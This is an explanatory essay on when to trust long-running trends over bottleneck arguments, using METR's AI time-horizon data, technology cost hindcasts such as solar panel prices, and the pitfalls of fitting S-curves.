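# When to trust a long-running trend over arguments from specific unsolved problems

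## What are the two kinds of argument, and why do they clash?

Trend extrapolation means forecasting a quantity by extending its past pattern, without fully explaining what drives it. Forecasters use it for the cost of solar panels, the power of computer chips and, increasingly, the abilities of AI systems. People who doubt such a forecast usually point to a bottleneck, which is a specific unsolved problem or scarce input that they expect to slow or stop the trend. The two groups can agree on all the data and still expect very different futures.

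A dispute from November 2026 shows how the two kinds of argument clash. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had just examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, a leading developer. It measured progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. On that index, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had run at about twice its earlier pace. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems) perhaps less than a year away. He saw no clear bottleneck before then, but allowed that one might appear.

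Twelve days later, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) used the same index in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* and reached a different conclusion. Forecasters convert index scores into the length of task that an AI system can handle. Naam compared these task lengths with OpenAI's and Google's data on AI use inside the two companies, and found them 33 and 41 times too long. He attributed the gap to the messiness of real work and the unreliability of the systems. He did not deny that the index is rising, and he called current abilities impressive, but he disagreed about what can be concluded from the rise.

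Task length in this debate is measured by METR's 50% time horizon, which is how long human experts take on tasks that an AI system completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on a set of tasks and ran AI systems on them too. From 2019 to 2025, the best systems' horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), adds that such abilities are getting harder to measure.

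### Growth, ceilings and reference classes

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period, as in 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. The doubling time is how long it takes to double. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski offers two rules of thumb in *Exponentially counterintuitive*. Something that grows x% a week doubles in roughly 72/x weeks, and ten doublings make it about a thousand times larger. With a doubling time of seven months, ten doublings take a little under six years and turn a time horizon of one minute into one of 17 hours.

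Forecasters usually plot exponential growth on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value instead of adding to it, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. On that scale it forms a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. A forecaster can extend the line with just a ruler, and can easily forget that the next doubling adds as much as all the growth before it.

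Nothing doubles forever. An S-curve starts exponential, slows, and levels off at a ceiling. Suppose an infection enters a town of 1,000 people, and every infected person meets one other person a week and infects anyone who doesn't already have it.

| Week | Cases if the town had no limit | Cases in a town of 1,000 | New cases that week in the town of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 64 | 62 | 31 |
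| 8 | 256 | 226 | 106 |
| 9 | 512 | 401 | 175 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 641 | 240 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 871 | 230 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 983 | 112 |

The inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, comes in week 10, when about half the town has caught the infection. In week 6 the two columns show 64 and 62, a difference too small to detect in a real count of patients. Somebody who says in week 6 that "this is really an S-curve" is correct but hasn't forecast anything, because they haven't said when growth will slow. To do that they would need to know the size of the town, which nobody can work out from the early case counts.

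Forecasts can also take an inside or an outside view, depending on where they get their evidence. The inside view uses the details of the case at hand, as when a couple planning a new kitchen list the jobs, add up the days and arrive at six weeks. The outside view uses a reference class, which is a set of past cases the forecaster considers similar. The couple could ask ten neighbours how long their kitchens took, hear an average of eleven weeks, and plan for eleven. Bottleneck arguments are mostly inside views. Trend extrapolation relies on the outside view, with other technologies or earlier years of the same trend as the reference class.

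The choice of reference class can determine a forecast before anyone looks at the evidence. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a combative forum post, granted that nobody has a good inside view of deep learning, the technique behind current AI, and then argued that the outside view does not support human-level AI before 2030 either. But a forecaster taking the outside view could ask how often steady trends have continued, or how often a technology that would transform everything has arrived when its enthusiasts predicted. In 2026 the post's author added a note, "It looks like I was wrong!", though one reversal cannot show which reference class was right.

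### Time trends, scaling laws and inputs

Much of the argument about AI trends comes from confusing time trends, scaling laws and input growth. A time trend describes how a quantity changes from year to year. A scaling law is a measured formula that relates an AI model's prediction error to its size, its training data and the computation used to train it. More loosely, it gives output per unit of input, and it does not include time as a variable. Input growth is how fast developers add computation and data. The time trend is the combined result of input growth and the scaling law.

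Suppose developers quadruple their computing power every year, and every quadrupling doubles the time horizon. A one-hour horizon grows to two hours after one year, four after two, and eight after three. Then money gets tight, and computing power only doubles each year. A quadrupling now takes two years, so the horizon also takes two years to double. If developers stop adding computing power, the horizon stops growing. The scaling law holds in all these cases, because quadrupling computing power would still double the horizon, but a forecast that assumed the horizon would keep doubling every year would be far too high. Evidence that the scaling laws still hold therefore doesn't rebut the argument that progress is about to slow.

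Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked this out for METR's trend. In their model the time horizon depends on effective computation, which is training computation multiplied by a factor for how efficiently the algorithms use it. If that dependence is a power law, then

growth rate of horizon = γ × (growth rate of training computation + growth rate of algorithmic efficiency)

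where γ is a constant. They put it at about 0.45, which means that ten times the training computation, with the algorithms unchanged, makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. Better algorithms come out of experiments, though, and experiments use computation as well. In the long run, on their assumptions, algorithmic efficiency grows in proportion to the growth of experimental computation. A slowdown in computing therefore hits twice, and the whole expression reduces to a simple proportion: if the growth rate of research computation halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon.

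They then used OpenAI's projection of its spending on computing, in which growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, they project that AI systems will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the trend line predicts. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

Those dates may not be reliable. The power law fits two families of models well over about four orders of magnitude of computation, but it flattens somewhat at the top, and if the flattening is real, the delays get longer. The assumption that computation, not research labour, limits better algorithms is weaker. Counting human staff as well barely changes the result, since halving the growth of computation then cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But that calculation leaves out AI systems that do research, and METR's findings at Anthropic a year later suggest that they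 already matter a great deal. The distinction itself depends only on the arithmetic, so these doubts don't affect it.

The pace of the trend has also changed since. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's 2026 revision of its estimates, put growth at about ten times a year, up from roughly three times a year before 2024. It projected that the faster pace would fade in 2026 or 2027, based only on limits to inputs. Part of the acceleration came from reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. A developer that uses 1% of its computation on reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold twice before it uses all of its computation. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the developer's total computation.

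### Four positions

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argues for following the trend by default (a sigmoid is an S-curve). He agrees that every exponential ends, and that the best forecasts come from understanding the process, as epidemiologists do when they know how many people are left to infect. When nobody understands the process, he uses Lindy's law, which predicts that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted already. Counting from 2019, AI's current run has lasted seven years, so the median forecast is seven more. The reasoning is that someone who observes a trend at a random moment in its life is unlikely to be seeing it just before it ends. For the trend to stop within two years, today would have to fall in the last two ninths of its whole span, which has a 22% chance. Alexander therefore thinks that anyone who expects an earlier stop should provide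 an explicit model.

The rule's reliability depends on its starting date. Alexander counts from the last time a trend changed shape, and if the pace of AI progress changed around 2024, the rule gives a median of about two years until the next change. It also doesn't predict whether progress will then speed up or slow down, and the change in 2024 was a speed-up.

Dwarkesh Patel argues from a specific unsolved problem, which is that AI systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep improving on the job as a human employee does. In an essay on the site of his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel reported spending more than a hundred hours building small AI tools for the show. He concluded that large companies are slow to adopt AI because it is hard to get ordinary humanlike labour out of these systems, chiefly for lack of continual learning, and that stodgy management has little to do with it.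 His later essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies building practice environments to teach models web browsing or Excel one skill at a time, and argues that this would not be worth doing if a humanlike learner were close. His argument is about timing, and he describes himself as "explosively bullish" about the long term. Mowshowitz replied to the first essay in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that, in his own experience, once the technology is ready and he has worked out how to make AI do something, it is done. Eric Drexler's *The Bypass Principle* describes another possibility, that progress goes around an obstacle and leaves it unsolved.

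A forecaster can also model each driver of the trend separately. Whitfill and his co-authors do this for computation. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, does it for the loop in which AI improves AI. More capable systems supply more research labour, which adds to the total research effort and so yields more capable systems. Davidson considers how strong each link is. Added labour had already sped up research at Anthropic about twofold without computation running short, which he thinks rules out the strongest claims about a computing bottleneck. A bottleneck could still slow research later, which he had always found the most plausible version of the claim. He therefore moved a long way towards expecting automated AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting an explosion of progress afterwards. This method lets other people see which link to dispute, but it always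 risks leaving out a driver that nobody has thought of.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, think that most of this misses the question. In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* they accept that a line which has been straight for many years will often stay straight for another year or two. But they say people want to know what happens in the world when the line reaches a given height. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, falls along a smooth line, but nobody could have used it to work out how well a model at a given level would play chess. Nor does anyone know where on the graph the ability to kill everyone lies. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes a related complaint about units. One degree Celsius is the same amount of heating anywhere on the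 thermometer, but no measure of AI has a step that always means the same amount of improvement, so even "exponential" may describe the measure more than the ability being measured. The time horizon was meant to address this kind of worry by stating ability in hours of human work, but Naam's factor of 33 suggests that the conversion still needs a lot of improvement.

### What would settle it

"Trends usually continue" and "all exponentials end" are both true, but forecasters can't use them to predict whether a particular trend will continue. They need conditions they can check before the outcome is known, and a rule for which argument should win when those conditions hold.

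The distinctions above suggest some possible rules. If the obstacle is a hard limit that can be calculated from physics, logic or arithmetic, it should outweigh the trend as the trend approaches it. The trend deserves more weight if the obstacle is an unsolved problem that many well-funded people can work on or avoid. If the trend depends on inputs that somebody must keep buying, the forecast should be based on how much they are likely to buy. And if the trend measures something other than the outcome of interest, even a perfect extrapolation leaves most of the work of predicting that outcome still to be done.

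Such rules need testing on a fair sample of cases. Alexander's essay includes a mock hall of fame of forecasters who predicted too early that a trend would bend, for birth rates, solar power and AI. The list covers only that kind of mistake. The same essay mentions the airspeed record, which climbed through several generations of engine and then stopped, so anyone who kept extending that trend was also wrong. Before weighing individual cases, it helps to know how large the errors of plain extrapolation have been across many technologies, because any cleverer rule has to have smaller errors.

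## How accurate is trend extrapolation across many technologies?

Forecasters can measure these errors by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from data that stops at a past date. For example, they can take the cost of acrylic fibre up to 1965, extend the trend, and compare the forecast with the actual cost in 1970. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) did this for 53 technologies.

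The data are yearly costs per unit, adjusted for inflation, mostly from a database that the Santa Fe Institute compiled from published studies. The 53 series include transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, American milk and Japanese beer, but 39 of them are chemicals and metals. Many cover only 15 or 20 years. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by more than half each year, while the cost of carbon black, a pigment and filler for tyres, fell by about 1% a year.

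For each technology, Farmer and Lafond started from every possible year and used only the latest six years of costs to forecast every later year up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. They chose such a short window to get as many tests as possible, but forecasters would normally use the whole record.

### The model and its errors

The forecasting rule is a general form of Moore's law. Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, and the general form has the cost of any technology falling by a constant percentage each year. Farmer and Lafond turned this into a statistical model, a random walk with drift:

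log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + a random surprise

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change in the logarithm of the cost. A drift of −0.10 means the cost falls by about 10% a year on average. The volatility, K, is the standard deviation of the yearly changes, so it measures how uneven the decline is. The autocorrelation, θ, is the extent to which one year's surprise carries over into the next. If θ is positive, a disappointing year tends to be followed by another.

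Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts starting from the latest cost were better on average than forecasts starting from a straight line drawn through past costs, especially for the next few years. Starting from the line assumes that costs will return to it after a shock. In a random walk, shocks are permanent, so if a shortage makes solar panels 20% more expensive this year, the forecast for every later year also rises by 20%.

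The model also predicts how wrong its own forecasts will be. For a forecast τ years ahead, made from m yearly changes and with no autocorrelation,

expected squared error in log cost = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term, τ, comes from surprises that haven't happened yet, and no amount of past data can reduce it. The second, τ²/m, comes from misjudging the drift. Somebody who gets the drift wrong by one percentage point a year will be out by about 20% after 20 years, and a longer record makes that mistake smaller. With autocorrelation, the formula becomes

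K² × [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²)

Suppose a product costs $100 today, and 20 yearly changes give a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.10. The central forecast for five years ahead is 100 × e^(−0.5), or $61. Without autocorrelation, the squared standard error is 0.01 × (5 + 25/20) = 0.0625, so the standard error is 0.25. A 90% range extends 1.73 standard errors either side of the forecast, rather than the usual 1.64, because 20 changes give only a rough estimate of the volatility. That is 0.43 on the logarithmic scale, so the actual cost should be within a factor of e^0.43, or 1.54, of the central forecast.

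| Years ahead | Central forecast | 90% range, no autocorrelation | 90% range, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $61 | $39 to $94 | $34 to $107 |
| 20 | $14 | $5 to $40 | $3 to $60 |

Extrapolation is much better at predicting that something will get a lot cheaper than at predicting its price. The 20-year range in the last column is too wide for a company to set a budget with. But the chance that the product will cost more than it does today falls from about 7% after five years to under 2% after 20, because the steady decline has had longer to outweigh the surprises.

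In the hindcasts, errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts. The version without autocorrelation was overconfident, predicting squared errors about half as large as the real ones. Setting θ to 0.63 fixed this at nearly every horizon, but Farmer and Lafond chose that value because it fitted the errors. When they estimated autocorrelation directly from the individual series, the average was only about 0.25. The higher value probably makes up for other things the model leaves out, such as lasting changes in the drift.

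Some of the 53 trends changed direction or speed, and the hindcasts include the resulting errors. So the forecast ranges already allow for trends breaking about as often as they did in these data. Somebody who objects that "the trend might not continue" needs a reason to think that this trend is more likely to break than those were. More than 11 years ahead, real progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

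When Farmer and Lafond lengthened the window of past data from four yearly changes to 16, forecast errors shrank about as much as they would if each technology had one stable drift. This is some evidence against discarding older data whenever the last few years look different.

### What happened to solar panels

Farmer and Lafond also published a forecast for solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. From 33 yearly price changes, they estimated a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. They gave about a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. For 2025, their formula gives a central forecast of $0.25 per watt, with a 90% range from $0.06 to $0.95. After adjusting for US inflation of a little over a third since 2013, the forecast is about $0.34 in 2025 dollars, with a range from $0.09 to $1.30.

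Actual solar panel prices in 2025 depended heavily on the buyer's location. The website Human Progress gives about $0.09 a watt at the end of the year, in a summary of the solar industry's annual roadmap. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), puts high-efficiency panels in Europe at $0.15 and panels that collect light on both sides at $0.27. American buyers paid $0.28 in November, according to PV Tech's *US solar module prices stabilise at US$0.28/W in November*.

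All of these prices are below the central forecast. The American price is fairly close to it, but $0.09 is at the bottom of the 90% range, and only about one outcome in 20 should be that low. Prices may not stay this low. Dardour and colleagues report that Chinese manufacturers with too many factories were selling panels close to or below what they cost to make. By late July 2026 the Chinese export price was $0.109, according to *Chinese TOPCon module prices fall as high-efficiency supply adds pressure* (2026).

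Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) uses Farmer and Lafond's figures for 2004 to 2009, then switches to prices for panels sold in Europe. Anyone who checks the forecast against that chart is therefore comparing slightly different measures of price.

Other energy technologies besides solar have also beaten the forecasts. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a test on six energy technologies, in which researchers compared forecasts from experts and statistical models with what happened. Every method predicted slower cost reductions than occurred. So extrapolation can underestimate progress, although sceptics usually warn that it overestimates it.

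However, solar electricity has stopped getting cheaper despite cheap panels. Dardour and colleagues estimate that electricity from new large plants cost an average of $43 per megawatt-hour in 2023, $43 in 2024 and $44 in 2025, after a fall of about 89% since 2010. Panels and inverters now make up only about 35% of the cost of building a plant, on average, and financing became more expensive in China, so even an accurate forecast of panel prices would have been a poor guide to the cost of solar electricity.

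### Does it help to know what drives the trend?

Moore's law makes predictions from the date alone. Under Wright's law, which comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing, cost falls by a constant percentage every time cumulative production (everything made so far) doubles. The idea is that manufacturers learn by making things. Economists call the resulting line an experience curve. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues estimated that the price of solar panels falls 23% per doubling (*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, 2017). VDMA's industry roadmap, *ITRPV 17 Edition* (2026), gives a figure of 26% for 1976 to 2025.

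Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, had already hindcast six rival formulas on 62 technologies.

| Formula | What cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best forecasts |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production a year earlier | Close to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Close behind, a little worse at long horizons |
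| Goddard | Annual production | Worst at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and annual production | Worse at long horizons |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Fitted the past well but forecast badly |

The Nordhaus formula did so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. Its extra parameter let it fit chance patterns in the old data that didn't recur. An elaborate model of AI progress built from a few years of data risks the same error.

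For all the others, the square root of the error in log cost grew by about 0.025 a year. This doesn't mean that the forecast cost was off by another 2.5% each year. Errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

Across 51 technologies, Lafond and colleagues found that Wright's law, which predicts costs from cumulative production, forecast only slightly better than a simple time trend, even though their hindcasts used the true future production figures, which no real forecaster would have. They explain that production usually grows exponentially and that adding it up over the years smooths out the jumps, so cumulative production grows at a nearly steady rate and adds little information beyond the date. For solar panels, the log of cumulative production grew by about 0.318 a year, and log price fell by 0.380 for each unit of that growth. Multiplying the two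 gives a change in log price of −0.121 a year, the same as the simple time trend.

The two laws give different forecasts only when production growth changes. If the growth of cumulative solar production halved, Wright's law would predict that prices fall by about 6% a year, while Moore's law would still predict about 11%. A forecast from Wright's law therefore also requires a forecast of how much people will buy. For example, the central projection in *From Sputnik to Starship* is that the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 now to $1,600 at the end of the decade and $300 in 2040, provided that the payload sent to orbit keeps growing at 13.3% a year.

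Nobody has shown that increased production causes costs to fall. Lafond and colleagues warn that causation could also run the other way, since people buy more of something when it gets cheaper. Coccia (2019), in *Technological Parasitism*, quotes a study of record-breaking performance in 28 fields of technology, in which Moore's law seemed "more fundamental" than Wright's. If that is right, slower production growth would slow progress by less than Wright's law predicts.

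### How far does this carry over to AI?

The first problem is survivorship, because the data mainly include technologies that did well enough to leave a record. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of data with no gaps, which excluded any invention abandoned after four years. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, whose cost rose by about 14% a year in their data. They chose which technologies to drop using each one's whole record, which a forecaster partway through that record couldn't have seen. Their results held up when they randomly removed half of the remaining 53, but this didn't test whether the results apply to technologies outside that group.

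AI has been improving for years and has already outlived the stage at which many inventions fail, so a fair comparison would be a technology that improved for six years and then stalled, rather than a failed prototype. The selection rule removes some of those stalled technologies, so the true error ranges for a trend like AI's are probably wider than the published ones. Estimating how much wider would require a list of the technologies that stalled.

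AI trends also tend to measure different things. A dollar per watt meant roughly the same thing in 1990 as in 2020, and a cost can keep halving for a very long time. A test score can't go above 100%, and a composite index has no natural unit, as Lewis complained. Farmer and Lafond had a mild version of this problem with television sets, which improved so much that the price of "one television" stopped meaning the same thing. The cost of getting an AI system to do a fixed task would match their data most closely. METR's time horizon is second best, since doubling it has a definite meaning.

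METR's original trend also has a short record, running from 2019 to 2025, which gives six yearly changes. For a forecast ten years ahead, the term in brackets in the first error formula is 10 + 100/6, or about 27, compared with 13 for the 33 yearly changes in the solar record. Testing more AI systems from the same years wouldn't help much, because Farmer and Lafond's method estimates the drift, or steepness of the trend, from only the first and last points, and everything in between cancels out. Extra points in the middle improve the estimate of how bumpy the trend is, but a better estimate of the drift requires more years of data.

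AI has also been improving faster than any of the 53 technologies in the sample. Doubling every seven months is a logarithmic rate of 1.19 a year, against 0.84 for DNA sequencing, the fastest of them. Technologies that improved faster were also more volatile, with volatility K roughly equal to 0.02 + 0.76 × the yearly rate of improvement, which gives about 0.92 for AI. If the relationship holds that far outside the data, and for abilities as well as costs, then a five-year forecast of the time horizon has a standard error of about four doublings, or 28 months of progress at the original pace, even without autocorrelation. This calculation is crude, and AI's progress may be steadier than the formula suggests. But the pace did jump from about threefold to about tenfold growth a year, which is roughly the size of change that such a volatility implies.

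The dependence on spending is the most serious difference, in my view of the evidence the weakest link in any comparison.

Almost every technology in these studies had growing production throughout its record. Nagy and colleagues note that annual production rarely fell much in their data, and Lafond and colleagues kept only technologies whose production grew. The hindcasts therefore show that costs keep falling predictably while production grows each year, but they contain very little evidence about what happens to costs when production stops growing.

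Farmer and Lafond's early work suggested that production departs from exponential growth more systematically than cost does. For AI, the counterpart of production is the computing power that developers buy for training and experiments, and Whitfill and his co-authors expect its growth to slow from about 2028. A forecaster can use the record of the 53 technologies, with wider error ranges, to extend the AI trend to 2027, but extending it to 2035 also means forecasting a decade of investment, which the hindcasts of cost did not test.

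## Can the data show that exponential growth is about to level off?

Forecasters often fit an S-curve to the data so far to estimate the ceiling where growth will level off, but this usually fails. Growth that is about to level off should have started to bend, and the estimated ceiling depends on that bend, which is smaller than the errors in the measurements. Because the data don't reliably show a coming slowdown, forecasters still have to guess at a decade of investment.

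The most common S-curve is the logistic curve, on which

growth rate = k × (1 − y/L)

where y is the current level, L is the ceiling and k is the growth rate at the very start. At 1% of the ceiling, growth still runs at 99% of its initial rate, and at 10% of the ceiling it runs at 90%. It falls to half at the inflection point, which is halfway up. Anyone who wants to find the ceiling early has to detect that missing 1%.

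Suppose an analyst measures a quantity in years 0, 3 and 6. If the quantity doubles every year, the results are 1, 8 and 64. Three points are enough to determine a logistic curve exactly, so the analyst can calculate its ceiling without any statistics. In the table, only the third measurement changes.

| Measurement in year 6 | Fitted ceiling | Fitted inflection point |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | None | Never |
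| 63.94 (0.1% lower) | 49,000 | Year 15.6 |
| 63.36 (1% lower) | 4,900 | Year 12.2 |
| 60.8 (5% lower) | 930 | Year 9.8 |
| 57.6 (10% lower) | 440 | Year 8.7 |
| 51.2 (20% lower) | 200 | Year 7.5 |

Between the second row and the last, the third measurement changes by a fifth and the ceiling changes by a factor of about 250. If the measurement comes out slightly above 64, no logistic curve fits, because the growth rate appears to be rising. The inflection point moves by only about eight years, since a ceiling ten times higher takes just 3.3 more doublings to reach. That shift is still large enough to change whether the trend is nearly over or has more than half its life left.

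*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that early data contain plenty of information about the initial growth rate and almost none about whatever eventually slows growth. After the inflection point this reverses, and new data give a good estimate of the ceiling.

They also ran a test with a logistic curve whose true ceiling was 1. They took five points from before the inflection point, added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The estimates averaged 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the correct growth rate. But they had assumed from the start that the ceiling was between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer, and nobody has a range like that for AI.

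Real growth may not follow a logistic curve either. Sandberg and colleagues describe a family of S-curves that are perfectly exponential until they reach half the ceiling, then start to slow. Before that point, even unlimited, error-free data couldn't distinguish a ceiling of 1,000 from a ceiling of a million. They also simulated two epidemics, each in a population with a small group and a large one. The groups' immunity and incubation periods were quite different in the two simulations, yet the case counts matched for 18 days before diverging sharply.

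The errors are biased as well as large. Fitted S-curves tend to put the inflection point close to the date of the forecast and the ceiling at about twice the current level. In another simulated epidemic, the fitted inflection point kept moving later along with the forecast date until the real inflection occurred. Similarly, one forecast from July 2020 predicted that the COVID-19 pandemic would peak that October, with 14.12 million infections in total. By the following year, the count was at least ten times as high.

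It helps a great deal to know the ceiling from something other than the growth data. For example, an epidemiologist who knows the size of the population can compare it with the number of people infected so far. No one has an equivalent number for AI abilities.

### An S-curve for AI

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted S-curves to METR's time horizons. METR had tested 28 models on 170 tasks, and the paper used the 15 models that METR classed as state of the art. These ranged from GPT-2, in February 2019, to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, in November 2025. A single S-curve put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

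They also modelled the time horizon as the product of an AI model's base ability and its reasoning ability. Reasoning here means working through a problem in steps before answering, which developers began explicitly training models to do with OpenAI's o1. With an S-curve for each ability, base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own on 6 June 2026.

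They compared the curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between a curve and METR's measurements. Its square root gives the size of a typical gap.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two-part model, S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two-part model, flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
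| Two-part model, exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The S-curves have much lower errors than METR's exponential, but all these errors come from the same 15 models that Ge and colleagues used for fitting, and most of their curves have more adjustable parameters than METR's line. They also judged every curve by squared error in minutes, which they had used to fit only the single S-curve. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, and Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to the successes and failures on individual tasks.

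The last row shows how much the fitting method matters. When the reasoning term in that model is close to zero, the model reduces to a single exponential like METR's. So if Ge and colleagues had fitted it to minimise squared error in minutes, it would have done at least as well as METR's line. Instead, its error is eight times larger. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

Measuring errors in minutes also gives the newest models nearly all the influence on the fitted curve. GPT-5's horizon is about 137 minutes, so a curve that misses it by 10% is off by about 13.7 minutes, and the squared error is about 188. For an older model with a five-minute horizon, a 10% miss is half a minute, and the squared error is 0.25. The same percentage miss therefore counts about 750 times as much for GPT-5. With logarithms, it counts the same for both models.

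A fit in minutes therefore depends mostly on about a year of recent models. Over such a short period the measurements lie close to a straight line, as does the middle of an S-curve. The logarithmic fit has the opposite weakness, since several years of older models can hide a recent bend. It still suits these data better because METR estimates each horizon on a logarithmic scale of task length, which makes the errors more like percentages than fixed numbers of minutes.

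The fitted inflection date of 6 June 2025 also implies a ceiling. A logistic curve is halfway up at its inflection point, and GPT-5 came out two months after that date, so a curve that passes within a few minutes of GPT-5's horizon must level off below about five hours. Later models went far beyond that, and by May 2026 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's original line also turned out too low, as did the two-part S-curve model, which stayed close to METR's line until July 2026.

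METR gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve. It has seen no sign of growth slowing, and small differences in early data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. The second reason is better, because the absence of a slowdown only rules out low ceilings. A logistic curve with a high enough ceiling fits exponential data just as well as an exponential does.

The same uncertainty affects forecasts of faster growth. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's task data, compared four shapes for the trend, including exponential growth, accelerating growth and a curve that levels off. All four fitted about equally well. The 95% range for when the horizon reaches 125 years was June 2031 to October 2033 under the exponential, and July 2028 to March 2032 under one of the accelerating curves.

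Ge and colleagues wanted "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", not to make a rigorous forecast, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. Their evidence supports that modest aim. But they also claim that the data do not support exponential growth even in the short term, and a later version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position*, has the subtitle "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially". Several different curves fit their fifteen data points, so the data can't support that claim. Scott Alexander gives the paper first place in the mock hall of fame in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. The ranking is fair to their fitted curve, but their argument about how growth might end doesn't depend on that curve.

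### When several S-curves multiply

That argument rests on a theorem about technologies with several components, each of which follows its own S-curve. Overall ability is the product of the components:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here x is time, k is the number of components, and σ is a logistic curve that rises from 0 to 1. The first component reaches its inflection point at time α, the second at 2α, and so on. The theorem requires α to be at least 2, so that the inflection points are reasonably far apart.

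A component grows exponentially well before its inflection point, by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time. Well after that point, it is close to 1, so multiplying by it changes almost nothing.

The growth rate of a product is the sum of its components' growth rates. Before time 0, all k components are growing exponentially, so the product grows at k times the rate of one. Each time a component levels off, the product's growth rate falls by the rate of one component. After the last inflection point, the product is at least a quarter of its final value, so it can grow by at most another factor of four.

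The proof shows that both approximations have limited error. Treating all the components past their inflection points as if they had reached 1 overstates the product by at most a factor of four, and treating the rest as pure exponentials overstates it by at most a factor of five.

With three components and α = 4, the inflection points come at times 4, 8 and 12.

| Time | Components still growing exponentially | Growth per unit of time at that moment |
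|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 20-fold |
| 6 | 2 | 7.4-fold |
| 10 | 1 | 2.7-fold |
| 14 | 0 | 1.1-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, this line gets less steep at every stage. It would be straight only if a new component started growing each time an old one levelled off. In the theorem, all k components are there from the beginning, but the same arithmetic applies when new ones arrive later. If a fourth component starts growing at time 6, the growth rate goes back up to where it started. Growth can therefore continue as long as new components keep arriving, and it fades after the last one.

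This gives people who trust the trend some reassurance. A sceptic may be right that one source of progress is running out, for example that larger base models have stopped helping much, and still be wrong about the overall trend. According to Ge and colleagues, this has already happened once, when reasoning took over from base models.

Sceptics can also fairly point out that a smooth record of past growth doesn't guarantee that another component will arrive, or arrive on time. If all the existing components level off before a new one starts, growth nearly stops until it does, and the past curve doesn't show how long that will take. Someone who extends METR's line is implicitly predicting more breakthroughs like reasoning, at about the rate of the past few years.

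The theorem doesn't settle which side is right, because the number of components is an assumption. Ge and colleagues put two in their model, so it has to level off after the second, whatever the data look like. They acknowledge this, and think people who know the field should judge whether to expect another advance as large as reasoning.

### What to assume when the data can't decide

Alexander's answer is Lindy's law, under which AI's seven-year trend has a median of seven more years to run. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott found a simple argument for it when he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, eight years after it was built. He reasoned that nothing was special about the timing of his visit, so there was a 50% chance that he had come during the middle half of the wall's life. In that case, the wall would last between 2.66 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. Gott published the method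 in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). The Copernican principle in astronomy is that the Earth is not in a special place.

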